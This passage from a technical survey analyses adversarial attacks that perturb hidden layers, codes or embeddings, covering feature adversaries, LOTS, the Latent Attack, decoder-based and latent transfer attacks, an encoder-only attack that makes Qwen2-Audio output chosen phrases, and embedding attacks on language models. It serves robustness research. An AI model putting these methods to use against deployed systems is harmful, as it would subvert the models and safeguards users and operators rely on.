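Xu and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-152 trained to resist pixel attacks, and counted it as successful when the true class dropped out of the top five. They set ε to 40% of the average change in rank caused by a pixel attack with a budget of about 10/255. Their attack succeeded on 97% of images, compared with 58% for the pixel attack. However, its largest pixel change averaged about 56/255, so training against small pixel changes could be expected to give little protection.

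In their human study, participants saw an original and an attacked image for 2.5 seconds each and chose the one that looked fake. If they couldn't tell, they would choose the original 50% of the time. They chose it in 36% of pairs according to the text and 41% according to one of the tables. The same table gives 30% for the pixel attack. This question is more lenient than the one Laidlaw and colleagues asked, because a person may see clearly that two images differ without knowing which is the original.

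The limits on single neurons explain only part of this result. They don't constrain how neighbouring neurons change together, and with VGG16 some images developed a checkerboard pattern. Xu and colleagues added a term that keeps neighbouring changes similar. It raised the share of attacked images that people judged to be real from 13% to 50% when the budget was 10% of the pixel attack's change in rank.

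They also compared ways of enforcing limits on activations when the attack can only change pixels, allowing each activation to move by 1% of its range. With their penalty, the attack kept 97% of the images within the limits and succeeded on 25.8%. With either clipping or the two-step method of Kumari and colleagues, it succeeded on 21.9% but left no image within the limits. Under the two-step method, the activation that went furthest past its limit moved on average about twice the allowed distance.

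## Finding an input that produces the hidden-layer change

To turn a hidden-layer perturbation into an adversarial example, a tester has to find an input that produces it. The usual method is matching. The tester fixes some target activations t and searches for a permitted input change that brings the network's activations as close to t as possible:

$$\min_{\|\mu\|\le\varepsilon}\;\|h(x+\mu)-t\|_2^2 .$$

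The search needs only the lower part h. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the distance with respect to the input, and after each step the tester projects μ back into the input budget. (Changing the code of a generative model and decoding it avoids matching altogether.)

The target can be the activations of another real input, or z + δ for a free perturbation δ. If it comes from a real input, that input produces it exactly, though perhaps no input close to x does. If the target is z + δ, possibly no input produces it exactly.

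### Copying another image's activations

Sabour and colleagues set the target t = h(x_g), where x_g is a second picture called the guide, and allow each pixel value of the original picture to change by at most 10 out of 255. They call the resulting pictures feature adversaries because the pictures resemble the guide in their activations and not just in their class.

The main test used 100 random pairs of pictures and targeted FC7, a late layer with 4,096 activations in CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. After the attack, none of the altered pictures kept its original class and 95% took the guide's class, although the objective doesn't include classes. On several other networks, 97% to 100% took the guide's class.

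On average, the other networks also misclassified 54% of the pictures made with one network, but usually not as the guide's class. The imitation of the guide is therefore mostly specific to the network used to make the picture. Some of the 54% may be ordinary errors, since classifiers of that period misclassified a sizeable share of unaltered ImageNet pictures.

At FC7, the altered picture's activations were on average only 12% as far from the guide's as the original picture's were. In 71% of pairs, the altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class. Sabour and colleagues also compared the altered activations with those of natural images near the guide and found them typical of that region, more so than the activations of adversarial examples they had optimised only to change the label. A detector that looks for unusual activations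 might therefore miss a feature adversary.

The method was less reliable with small pictures and handwritten characters, where some cases needed a budget so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed at FC7 in a version of CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, although it worked on that network's class scores.

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) replaces the optimiser with a simpler loop, called layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), that accepts any target activations. Each step computes the gradient of half the squared distance to the target and scales it so that the largest change to any pixel value is one brightness level. The loop keeps an unrounded copy of the picture for the next step and rounds another copy to whole brightness levels. Only the rounded copy counts as a result, because an ordinary image file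 can't store fractions of a level.

Rozsa and colleagues tested LOTS on face recognition. Starting from photographs of 12 people, they tried to imitate each of the 2,622 people that the VGG Face network was trained to recognise. The target for each person was an average over up to 50 photographs, so possibly no single photograph produces it exactly. About 98.3% of attempts succeeded when the network's own class output decided the identity. Each starting face failed on 41 to 45 targets, and these were mostly the same from face to face. The researchers suspect that the network recognises these people poorly even without an attack.

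When the system instead compared activations with the stored averages, the attack reached every target. Rozsa and colleagues conclude that such systems are easier to attack, but the two tasks also differ in difficulty. The comparison system accepts any face within a threshold that the researchers set to allow one false match in 1,000. An altered face fools the classifier only if it scores higher for the target than for each of the 2,621 other people. LOTS allows up to 500 steps and doesn't separately limit the total change, so its success rates can't be compared directly with results at 10/255.

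### Matching a free perturbation

The Latent Attack of Kumari and colleagues has no second picture to imitate. It computes its own target and then tries to reach it:

1. Run h on the current image to get its activations.
2. Take several PGD steps on the activations to raise the classifier's loss, staying within the hidden-layer budget. The result is the target.
3. Keep the target fixed and take several steps on the image that bring its activations closer to the target, staying within the input budget.
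4. Start again from the new image, for a set number of rounds.

The published algorithm misprints h as g where it computes the activations of an image. It also appears to centre the input projection on the image from the start of each round. Taken literally, this would let the total change exceed the budget, so an implementation should centre the projection on the original x.

The small example from the earlier sections shows what a single round does. The input (1, 1) gives the activations (1, 1, 2) and a score of 0.5, and the class flips below zero. The best free perturbation of length 0.5 is δ = (−0.354, −0.354, 0), which lowers the score to −0.207. The matching loss is

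$$\|W\mu-\delta\|_2^2=(\mu_1+0.354)^2+(\mu_2+0.354)^2+(\mu_1+\mu_2)^2 .$$

The first two terms are smallest when both inputs fall by 0.354. The last term arises because δ leaves the third activation unchanged, while h always sets it to the sum of the other two. The sum of all three terms is smallest at μ = (−0.118, −0.118).

Gradient descent on half this loss, with a step size of 0.2, reduces the distance to the target from 0.5 to 0.424, 0.411 and 0.409 in its first three steps. The distance can't fall below 0.408. At that minimum the score is 0.264, so the flip has disappeared.

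| Method | μ | Distance the activations move | Distance left to z + δ | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free perturbation | none | 0.5 | 0 | −0.207 | B |
| One round of matching | (−0.118, −0.118) | 0.289 | 0.408 | 0.264 | A |
| Best input change that moves the activations by 0.5 | (−0.204, −0.204) | 0.5 | 0.460 | 0.092 | A |
| Three rounds of matching | (−0.354, −0.354) | 0.866 | 0.707 | −0.207 | B |

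Optimising the input directly with the closed-form step from the previous section, under the same activation budget, lowers the score more than matching does but ends further from the target. Matching lowers the score less because it also limits changes to the third activation, which does not affect g, and because it uses only 0.289 of the 0.5 allowed.

Repeating the rounds solves this problem. Each round computes a new δ from the current activations and lowers both inputs by another 0.118. The class flips in the third round. By then the activations have moved 0.866, which exceeds the hidden-layer budget of 0.5 because that budget applies to each round separately. Only the input budget limits the whole attack. If no input value may change by more than 0.2, the score can't fall below 0.1, however many rounds the tester runs.

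Using a longer δ has a similar effect. With a length of 1.1 in the same direction, one round gives μ = (−0.259, −0.259) and a score of −0.019, which flips the class. The remaining distance is 0.898, more than twice as large as in the failed attempt, so a small remaining distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

### Comparison with an ordinary input attack

Kumari and colleagues compared the Latent Attack with PGD on the input, using classifiers trained to resist PGD. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

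| Dataset | Latent Attack | PGD | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90.78% | 92.52% | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.87% | 23.01% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.46% | 47.41% | 10 |

Each of these test sets has 10,000 images, so the Latent Attack fooled the classifier on about 174 more MNIST images than PGD did and 14 more CIFAR-100 images, but 5 fewer CIFAR-10 images. Only the MNIST difference is large enough to matter.

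PGD would probably have been the stronger attack on both CIFAR datasets with more steps. Elsewhere in the paper, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy from 47.12% to 46.19% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.72% to 22.21% on CIFAR-100. Those figures come from networks with a little more adversarial training, but the drops are several times larger than the differences between the two attacks.

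The Latent Attack's figures also come from the best layer for each dataset, which was the first layer sampled for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and the second for CIFAR-10. Choosing the layer after seeing the results gives the attack a small advantage. But a tester can fairly run the attack at every layer and keep the strongest result for each image, as long as PGD gets the same total number of steps.

For an ordinary classifier, matching is mainly useful as an additional attack. It follows a different path from PGD and may fool the network on images where PGD gets stuck. Its advantage is clearer when the tester can't compute a loss at the output, or when the target, like a new person's face, isn't one of the network's classes.

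### Which changes are within reach

A small input change μ moves the activations by about Jμ, where J is the Jacobian of h. The range of J is the set of all vectors of this form. Any δ splits into a part inside the range and a part at right angles to it, and to first order no input change can produce the second part. In the small example, every reachable change is at right angles to (1, 1, −1). The part of δ along that direction has length 0.408, which equals the distance left after matching.

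Being inside the range isn't enough, because producing the change may take too large an input. The singular value decomposition makes this precise. It pairs directions v_i at the input with directions u_i at the hidden layer, so that moving the input by 1 along v_i moves the activations by σ_i along u_i. Without an input budget, the smallest μ that gives the best match is

$$\mu=\sum_{\sigma_i>0}\frac{u_i\cdot\delta}{\sigma_i}\,v_i .$$

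Because of the division by σ_i, moving the activations along a direction with a small σ_i takes a large input change. If σ_i is 0.01, moving them by 0.5 along u_i takes an input change of length 50. Adversarial training can make the required change even larger if it trains h to shrink the changes that an input attack would use.

The number of activations in a layer also limits which changes an input can produce. CaffeNet's input has 154,587 values, while its second convolutional layer, Conv2, has 186,624 activations. To first order, changing the input therefore can't move Conv2's activations in at least 32,037 independent directions. A δ drawn uniformly from all directions would have, on average, at least 17% of its squared length in those directions. FC7 has 4,096 activations, fewer than the input has values, so this count doesn't rule out any direction there.

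All of this treats the network as linear, which is a poor approximation even for changes of 10/255. Sabour and colleagues tested it by replacing h with its linear approximation around the original picture and solving the matching problem. The resulting pictures' distance from the guide at FC7 never fell below 80% of the original distance, while the full search, which recomputes the gradient as the input changes, reduced it to 12%. Nonlinearity can therefore help an attacker, because activations that seem unreachable under the linear approximation at x may become reachable once the input has moved. It can also prevent a match, for example when δ would require a negative activation after a ReLU.

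Some common network blocks can produce any activations at all if their input is unrestricted. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove this for blocks with pre-layer normalisation, which most current language models use. Such a block computes

$$y=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

where LN rescales x to a standard size and f is any continuous function. Because LN(x) has a limited size, f can only add a limited amount, say at most M. To produce a given y, the input has to satisfy x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side always lies within a distance M of y, so it maps the ball of radius M around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind leaves at least one point where it is, and that point is the input needed. (LN is continuous if its denominator includes a small constant, as it does in practice.)

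The result doesn't hold in general for plain layers with ReLU or for softmax attention without the normalisation and the added x. It also applies only to blocks with as many outputs as inputs, so it doesn't cover the step from CaffeNet's pixels to its larger second layer. Most importantly for a tester, it doesn't limit how far the input can move, so the required x may be far from the original input. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that an input can exist without there being an efficient way to find it.

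### Why depth makes matching harder, and when it doesn't

The Latent Attack worked best at early layers, likely for several reasons. With more layers to invert, J changes more from one step to the next, and the activations have to satisfy more of the relations that the layers below impose. A perturbation chosen only to break g will usually violate some of these relations, and its effect may depend on the part that violates them.

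The results of Sabour and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since deep layers were easier to match in their experiments. The table shows how far the altered picture's activations remained from the guide's, as a share of the original distance.

| Pixel budget | Conv2 | Norm2 | FC7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 10/255 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 25/255 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

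The number of activations explains only part of this. The Norm2 layer, which normalises Conv2's output after pooling, has less than a quarter as many activations as Conv2 but is no easier to match. The third convolutional layer has more activations than Norm2, yet the search got closer to its target there.

Training doesn't seem to be the cause either. At 10/255, the share left at FC7 was again 0.12 with random orthonormal weights, and it was 0.26 with ordinary random weights. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the structure of deep networks is an important factor. Many layers in a row can magnify a small input change into a large change in the late activations.

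The two sets of results come from different kinds of target and different networks. A guide's activations satisfy every relation that the lower layers impose, at any depth, because a real picture produced them. The activations z + δ may not satisfy those relations. Kumari and colleagues attacked classifiers trained to resist input changes of the size the attack was allowed, whereas Sabour and colleagues attacked ordinary ones. Matching both kinds of target at every layer of the same network would show which difference matters more.

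This suggests that a tester should choose the target before the layer. A deep layer suits a target taken from a real input, particularly in a network without adversarial training. For a free perturbation, it is safer to start with early layers and to treat failure to find a matching input at a deep layer as weak evidence of robustness.

### An attack through an audio encoder

Matching is particularly convenient when only the lower part of a system is public. For example, many models that answer spoken questions use an audio encoder, often an open-source one, and pass its output to a language model. Someone with access to only the encoder can compute everything that matching requires.

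Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) tested this on the model Qwen2-Audio in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*. They used the encoder's output for a recording of a chosen phrase as the target, and looked for a single perturbation that could be added to any recording to bring the encoder's output close to that target. They limited the perturbation's amplitude to 0.02 at every point of the waveform. The loss was the cosine distance to the target, averaged over short time frames, and its gradient did not pass through the language model.

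They made one perturbation for each of three phrases and tested it on 1,000 recordings from each of three speech datasets that they had not used to compute it. An attempt succeeded if the model's output matched the phrase, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For one phrase, they also accepted common alternative spellings. Average success over the datasets ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%, depending on the phrase. For a single phrase and dataset, the lowest rate was 61.0%, on one-second recordings, and the highest was 97.7%.

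Random noise within the same amplitude limit never succeeded, but this control rules out little, because random noise would hardly ever produce one particular phrase at any volume. The perturbations also worked on speakers and recordings that were not used in the search, which is better evidence. They must affect the encoder in much the same way across many inputs, which a perturbation computed for a single recording could not show.

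As with feature adversaries, a real input produced the target. The experiment therefore shows that a bounded change to the sound can imitate another recording well enough to change the answer, but not that a real input could produce an arbitrary perturbation of the encoder's output.

### Text, where inputs come in steps

Pixel values also come in steps, but the steps are small. Under a budget of 10/255, each pixel value can take up to 21 levels, and rounding changes it by at most half a step. Text has no such small steps, because a language model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a fixed embedding. An attack can move an embedding by any small amount, but the result may not match any token that a user could type.

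The obvious conversion is to replace each perturbed embedding v with the token whose embedding is closest:

$$t^{*}=\arg\min_{t}\;\|v-e(t)\|,$$

where e(t) is the embedding of token t. For small perturbations, this simply undoes the attack. Suppose the nearest other token is a distance d away. After a perturbation shorter than d/2, the original token is still less than d/2 away and every other token is more than d/2 away, so the projection returns the original token.

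*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that in BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the closest two token embeddings are 0.030 apart in the L∞ norm. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The paper studies perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002, but even for the closest pair, a perturbation would have to reach at least 0.015 before the nearest token could change. The paper therefore presents its perturbation budgets as a model of continuous perturbations, not of word substitutions.

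Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, checked the conversion directly on a larger model, Llama 3.2 3B. They perturbed the embeddings of texts from six tasks, ranging from emotion recognition to news summaries, with one PGD step and an L2 budget of 0.1. They then found the token with the highest cosine similarity to each perturbed embedding. No token changed in any task. Even in the closest cases, the original token's similarity was 0.07 to 0.13 higher than any alternative's.

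Perturbed embeddings can still lower a model's score considerably before they are converted back to tokens. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, PGD on the embeddings lowered the average score from 53.15 to 32.34 for a model trained on the tasks one after another. If the perturbed embeddings all map back to their original tokens, the text is unchanged, so the model's score on it is too.

Larger perturbations do lead to other tokens, but their effect tends to disappear when those tokens' embeddings are used instead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, trained a single vector that changed a model's behaviour when placed before a question. When they replaced the vector with the nearest token's embedding, the attack loss generally returned to about its level before training.

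They tried several ways of making the vector survive the conversion:

- They added random noise to the vector during training so that it would work over a wider region. Training still succeeded with a noise level of 0.2, ten times the typical spread of the model's embedding values, but the projected vector failed.
- They projected the vector every 300 steps and then continued training. The loss jumped at each projection, and the jumps didn't shrink over time.
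- They measured closeness with the L1 norm and cosine similarity as well as L2, and also reduced the number of dimensions first. None of these changes preserved the effect.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the projection moves the vector further than it can tolerate. Their evidence is indirect, because it consists of losses before and after projection rather than distances. The noise experiment suggests that distance may not be the whole explanation. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, noise of 0.2 per dimension has a length of about 12.8, while an embedding with a spread of 0.02 has a length of about 1.3. One might expect a vector that tolerates so much noise to tolerate a move to a nearby token.

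The vector may have grown very long during training, which would make the noise relatively small and leave every token far away. Alternatively, random noise may mostly miss the few directions the effect depends on, while the projection removes exactly those directions. Reporting the vector's length and its distance to the chosen token would help distinguish these explanations.

### Text and deeper layers

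At deeper layers, the activations at each position depend on all the tokens up to that point, but a tester can still search for a matching text one position at a time. Mishra and colleagues used an inversion algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activations match, and moves on to the next position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a text of ten tokens, this takes at most a million trials, compared with 10⁵⁰ for trying every possible text. The method assumes the text has the same length as the original.

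Steered activations match no token exactly, so Mishra and colleagues also took the closest token at each position. This usually recovered the original prompt, and otherwise gave one that differed only slightly. The model always responded to these reconstructed prompts as it does without steering. Stronger steering didn't lead to other prompts either. The steering vector changed the model's behaviour without moving the activations towards those of any other text the search considered.

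Some text could still have the same effect on behaviour. Mishra and colleagues found longer prompts that made a model behave much as it did under steering. But as these prompts became more effective, their activations moved further from the steered ones, so a search that minimised that distance would have favoured the less effective prompts.

A hidden-layer attack and an input attack can therefore give very different results for the same model. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist hidden-layer perturbations, a method called latent adversarial training. A simple input-side attack succeeded on none of their 572 test prompts, while steering succeeded on 91%. A stronger search over tokens might still find prompts that work.

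## Producing the adversarial input with a decoder

Matching starts from a change in the activations and looks for an input that produces it. A tester can skip that search by perturbing the code of an autoencoder instead. The encoder, Enc, compresses the image x into a code u, the tester adds a perturbation Δu, and the decoder, Dec, turns the sum back into an image:

$$u=\mathrm{Enc}(x),\qquad x'=\mathrm{Dec}(u+\Delta u).$$

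The attack computes the classifier's loss on x′, then backpropagates through the classifier and the decoder to get the gradient for updating Δu. Every Δu yields an image, but the search covers only images the decoder can make. A successful attack also doesn't show which of the classifier's layers is fragile.

### What a decoder adds and leaves out

Suppose an encoder averages the two input values into a single number u, and a decoder turns u into the input (u, u). The classifier from the small example computes the score x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and chooses class A when the score is above zero. The input (1.2, 0.8) has a score of 0.5. The encoder maps this input to 1, which the decoder turns into (1, 1), so both values have changed by 0.2 before any attack begins.

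Lowering the code to 0.7 gives (0.7, 0.7), with a score of −0.1, and the class flips to B. The largest change is 0.3 when measured from the reconstruction and 0.5 when measured from the original, so a tester has to say which one the reported distance uses.

The same decoder would miss other failures. If the score were x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, every decoded input would score 0.1, so no code could change the class. But lowering x₁ alone by slightly more than 0.1 would change the class of the input (1, 1). A failed decoder attack is therefore evidence only about the images that the decoder can make.

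Real decoders also exclude many possible pictures. The autoencoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion represents a 256 by 256 pixel picture, which has 196,608 pixel values, with a code of only 4,096 numbers. To first order, changing the code therefore can't move the picture in about 98% of the independent directions in pixel space.

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, measured what this autoencoder does to ImageNet pictures without any attack. The reconstructions had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 25.98 decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

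$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-20\log_{10}(\text{root-mean-square pixel change}),$$

so a picture with this PSNR differs from the original by about 12.8/255 per pixel value. If no pixel value changed by more than 8/255, the PSNR would be at least 30.1. Reconstruction alone must therefore break that budget for some pictures. It also gave an average attack success rate of 10.2% across the classifiers tested, although some of these errors may also occur on the original pictures. A tester should record this rate first, because an attack deserves no credit for errors that encoding and decoding cause.

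### Cutting the decoder in two

A decoder is itself a stack of layers, so the perturbation can go into any of them. Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, cut the decoder into a first part, Dec₁, and a second part, Dec₂, and add a perturbation p between them:

$$\min_{p}\;\mathrm{distance}\big(\mathrm{Dec}_2(\mathrm{Dec}_1(u)+p),\,x_0\big)\quad\text{subject to a wrong answer from the classifier},$$

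where x₀ is the unperturbed image. If Dec₁ does nothing and Dec₂ is the whole decoder, p is a change to the code. If Dec₁ is the whole decoder and Dec₂ does nothing, p is an ordinary change to the pixels.

Moving the cut towards the pixels can only add to the images an attack can reach. Any code change Δu has the same effect as the later perturbation p = Dec₁(u + Δu) − Dec₁(u), but many later perturbations correspond to no code change. So the smallest change that fools the classifier can't grow as the cut moves later, provided the search finds it. However, perturbations that correspond to no code change may produce images that the full decoder would never produce from any code.

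The choice of layer also affects what the changes look like. Čermák and Adam used the decoder of BigBiGAN, a generative model, to perturb photographs of animals until a classifier labeled them "broccoli". When they perturbed the first intermediate layer, one bird turned completely black against a uniform background. Perturbing the third layer produced almost pixel noise. They recommend a layer in between, where the changes affected fur texture or the length of a beak. They chose the animal pictures by hand, so the examples don't show how often each kind of change occurs.

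The search starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as a picture of broccoli, and moves it towards x₀. Whenever a step would restore the right answer, the algorithm searches the line back to the last misclassified point until it finds another misclassified point. This takes a finite number of trials if the classifier's scores change continuously with the perturbation. Every result is misclassified by construction, so the attack should be judged by the distance and not by its 100% success rate. The choice of broccoli picture visibly changed the result when the network was cut early, but hardly did when it was cut late.

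On 90 random handwritten digits, the decoder attack needed an average L2 distance of 15.28 to fool an ordinary classifier, compared with 7.85 for the pixel attack of Carlini and Wagner. Čermák and Adam then minimised the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move across the picture. By that measure, the decoder attack averaged 0.08 and the pixel attack 1.77, but the comparison favours the decoder attack because the pixel attack was minimising L2. For photographs, the distance is measured from the decoded image x₀, not the original, so it leaves out the reconstruction error.

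### The Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar and colleagues perturb the code itself, and aim to fool classifiers other than the one used to compute the attack, which they call the surrogate. They minimise

$$-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(f(t_k(x')),y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;|x'_i-x_i|-\varepsilon\big).$$

The first term is the surrogate's loss, averaged over K randomly altered copies t_k(x′) of the decoded picture. The second is a hinge penalty on the n pixel values, with ε = 16/255 and λ = 10. The attack runs as follows:

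1. Encode the picture at 256 by 256 pixels with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5.
2. Decode the current code and make four copies of the result. Resize each to a random size between 224 and 288 pixels with a random interpolation method, then crop it near the centre, shifting the crop by up to 8 pixels.
3. Compute the objective and update the code with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.1.
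4. After every tenth step, smooth Δu with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 0.5.
5. Stop after 150 steps and decode.

The copies are there because the decoder produces 256 by 256 pixel images, while classifiers usually take 224 by 224. A perturbation that works with only one resizing method would often fail on a system that uses another.

The smoothing works because the code is a small grid whose layout matches the picture's. The filter leaves a uniform shift of the grid unchanged but shrinks a checkerboard pattern to about a third of its strength. Step 150 is also a smoothing step, so it removes part of the attack's last updates just before the final decoding.

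### Why the attack does not clip

Shaar and colleagues give two reasons for limiting the change with a penalty rather than by clipping, as an attack on pixels would. Clipping the code wouldn't limit the pixel change consistently, because the decoder is nonlinear and the same code change can alter one picture more than another. Clipping the decoded picture would limit the pixel change, but the search has to continue from a code, and encoding the clipped picture doesn't preserve the effect of the clipping.

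The toy decoder shows the second problem when the original is (1.2, 0.8) and the L∞ budget is 0.1. Clipping changes the attack output from (0.7, 0.7) to (1.1, 0.7), which raises its score from −0.1 to 0.3 and restores class A. Encoding and decoding the clipped input gives (0.9, 0.9), whose first value differs from the original's by 0.3. No output of this decoder fits the budget, because the reconstruction error alone exceeds it.

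Despite both reasons, the tester can still clip the picture once at the end. The decoder probably couldn't produce the clipped picture, but it is still a valid input, and running the classifiers on it would give a success rate under a true limit of 16/255.

### Success on other classifiers

The test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and nine classifiers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 89.9% of the time on average. Shaar and colleagues report 83.4% for P2FA, the best of seven other attacks. The printed average for another of the seven, BFA, is 82.7%, but its individual results average 83.9%, which would make BFA the best.

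These averages include ResNet-50 itself, on which the attack always succeeded. Without it, the attack averages 88.7% and BFA 82.2%. The whole advantage comes from four classifiers based partly or entirely on transformers, where the attack averaged 86.5% and BFA 72.8%. On ViT-B/16, the hardest of them, the rates were 71.3% and 49.5%. P2FA did better on all four of the other convolutional classifiers, with 97.8% against 91.4% on MobileNetV2, for example.

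Shaar and colleagues attribute the gain to the decoder's preference for smooth changes. On 100 pictures, the attack's perturbations were more concentrated in coarse patterns than those of the pixel attacks. There is a simple reason to expect this. If J is the decoder's Jacobian and ∇ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a small step of size α along the gradient for the code changes the picture by about

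$$\alpha\,JJ^{\top}\nabla .$$

This strengthens the components of ∇ in directions where the decoder responds strongly and removes the components the decoder can't produce. The removed components are likely to include fine noise specific to one classifier.

Coarse changes should also be harder for a defence to remove. Against DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, the attack succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the next best attack. But larger changes to the pictures could also explain both this result and the gain on transformers.

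### Whether the soft budget holds

A picture whose pixel values all stay within 16/255 of the original has a PSNR of at least 24.05. The attack's pictures average 22.26, so some of them must exceed that 16/255 budget. The table shows how each component affects success and picture quality, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column converts the PSNR into a typical change per pixel value.

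| Version | Average success | PSNR | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 10.2% | 25.98 | 12.8/255 |
| Search over codes | 96.8% | 19.87 | 25.9/255 |
| Search with pixel penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 | 24.8/255 |
| Search with altered copies | 98.1% | 19.31 | 27.6/255 |
| Search with smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 | 18.1/255 |
| All three | 89.9% | 22.26 | 19.7/255 |

The penalty is meant to enforce the budget but has little effect. Smoothing limits the perturbation far more, although it doesn't depend on ε. Shaar and colleagues also varied ε from 4/255 to 32/255, and success stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%. This is understandable because that change in ε alters the penalty on a given picture by at most 10 × 28/255, or about 1.1, while the classifier's loss rises by 4.6 every time the probability of the right class falls by a factor of 100. The stated 16/255 is therefore a setting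 of the attack and doesn't describe its results, so it isn't comparable to the budget of an attack that clips.

P2FA's images have an average PSNR of 26.92 dB, which corresponds to a change of about 11.5/255 per pixel value. The Latent Transfer Attack changes pixels about 1.7 times as much. However, the two attacks have almost equal LPIPS distances (0.235 and 0.232), so whether the Latent Transfer Attack is better at equal distance depends on which measure is used.

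The problem is greater when VGG-16 is the surrogate. Shaar and colleagues report their largest advantage with it, 98.4% against 79.3% for the next best attack, and suggest that VGG-16 relies on simple features that other classifiers share. But these images have a PSNR of only 18.75 dB, which means a typical change of about 29/255 per pixel value, and that may explain much of the advantage.

People usually noticed the changes made by the Latent Transfer Attack. Eight participants saw one picture at a time and said whether it was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of untouched pictures to be original, compared with only 19.0% of those from the Latent Transfer Attack, 11.5% from P2FA and 57.0% from DiffAttack. DiffAttack also uses a generative model, but its average success rate was only 51.1%. The Latent Transfer Attack was also slow, taking 38 seconds per picture on one graphics card,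 compared with 2 seconds for BFA.

Shukla and Banerjee go further and set no margin. Their generator, an encoder and decoder, turns each image directly into an altered one. Instead, the training loss penalizes the L1 distance between the two images, giving it a weight of 0.9 and giving changing the class a weight of 0.1. This discourages large changes on average but does not guarantee a small change to any single image.

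A more serious problem is that the attacked network, the discriminator, is trained alongside the generator, and half of its training loss rewards it for assigning generated images to the attacker's target class. The 92.86% success rate on handwritten digits therefore measures how well the two networks learned to produce the target class together. The training also made the discriminator less accurate on unaltered images. In the targeted tests on CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged 71.7%, compared with 93.7% for the baseline classifier. A robustness test has to keep the classifier's weights fixed while the generator is trained.

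### Decoders that invert exactly

Reconstruction error disappears with a normalising flow, a generative model made of layers that are all reversible. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, use the flow Glow. Its main building block splits the numbers into two groups, a and b, leaves a alone, and changes b by an amount that depends on a:

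$$b'=b\,e^{s(a)}+t(a),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad b=\big(b'-t(a)\big)\,e^{-s(a)} .$$

The functions s and t can be neural networks of any complexity, because reversing the block never requires inverting them. Encoding a picture and then decoding the result returns the same picture, apart from rounding. The architecture guarantees this even if the flow is poorly trained, provided the computation is numerically stable.

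A flow's code has as many numbers as the picture, so the decoder can produce any picture, including pure noise and ordinary adversarial examples. The limit on Δu is therefore the only thing keeping the result plausible.

That limit does not tightly control how much the pixels change. On CIFAR-10, Yüksel and colleagues limited Δu to an L2 length of 1 and took three gradient steps. The largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.44, or about 112/255, compared with 0.03 for the PGD attack they tested. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 58.8%. Random changes to the code changed the pixels almost as much (0.41) but left accuracy at 90.5%, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

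A classifier trained on PGD perturbations had 36.2% accuracy, which was worse than the ordinary classifier. The decoded changes were about 15 times larger than those it had trained on, so this result doesn't contradict its robustness to PGD. Testing both kinds of change requires running both attacks.

### Moving the search into pixels

*LatentStealth* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the decoder only to find a starting point. The method attacks models that estimate a person's pose and body shape from a photograph. It adds random noise to the photograph's Stable Diffusion latent code, decodes the result, and takes the difference from the original photograph as a first perturbation. It then updates that perturbation three times directly in pixels, keeping every change within 0.05. The decoder usually could not have produced the final picture.

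The method avoids updating the code to save memory. In their tests on four models, it used between 7.5 and 12.8 gigabytes, while updating the code took at least 43. They attribute the higher memory use to the size of the decoder's Jacobian, but backpropagation doesn't have to build that matrix. It has to store the decoder's activations, which take memory in proportion to the size of the picture. The Latent Transfer Attack makes 150 updates through the same kind of decoder, and Shaar and colleagues timed it on a 32-gigabyte graphics card.

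One of these models, SMPLer-X-L, misplaced points on the body by an average of 43.3 mm on clean photographs. Decoding a noisy code raised this error to 50.5 mm, and the full method raised it to 91.5 mm. The same kind of updates starting from random pixel noise raised it to 69.9 mm. So most of the added error comes from the pixel updates, though the decoded starting point seems to strengthen the attack.

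Updating the code instead gave 47.7 mm, less than making no updates. A working search should have improved on its starting point, so this probably reflects poor settings or too few steps, not a weakness of code-space attacks. Li and colleagues also describe an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, but each update uses the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels, and three queries could not supply that gradient.

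### Bounds on the decoded change

Li and colleagues support the claim that their starting perturbation is small with a first-order bound. If the code changes by ηn, where n is Gaussian noise and η is 0.05, the picture changes by about

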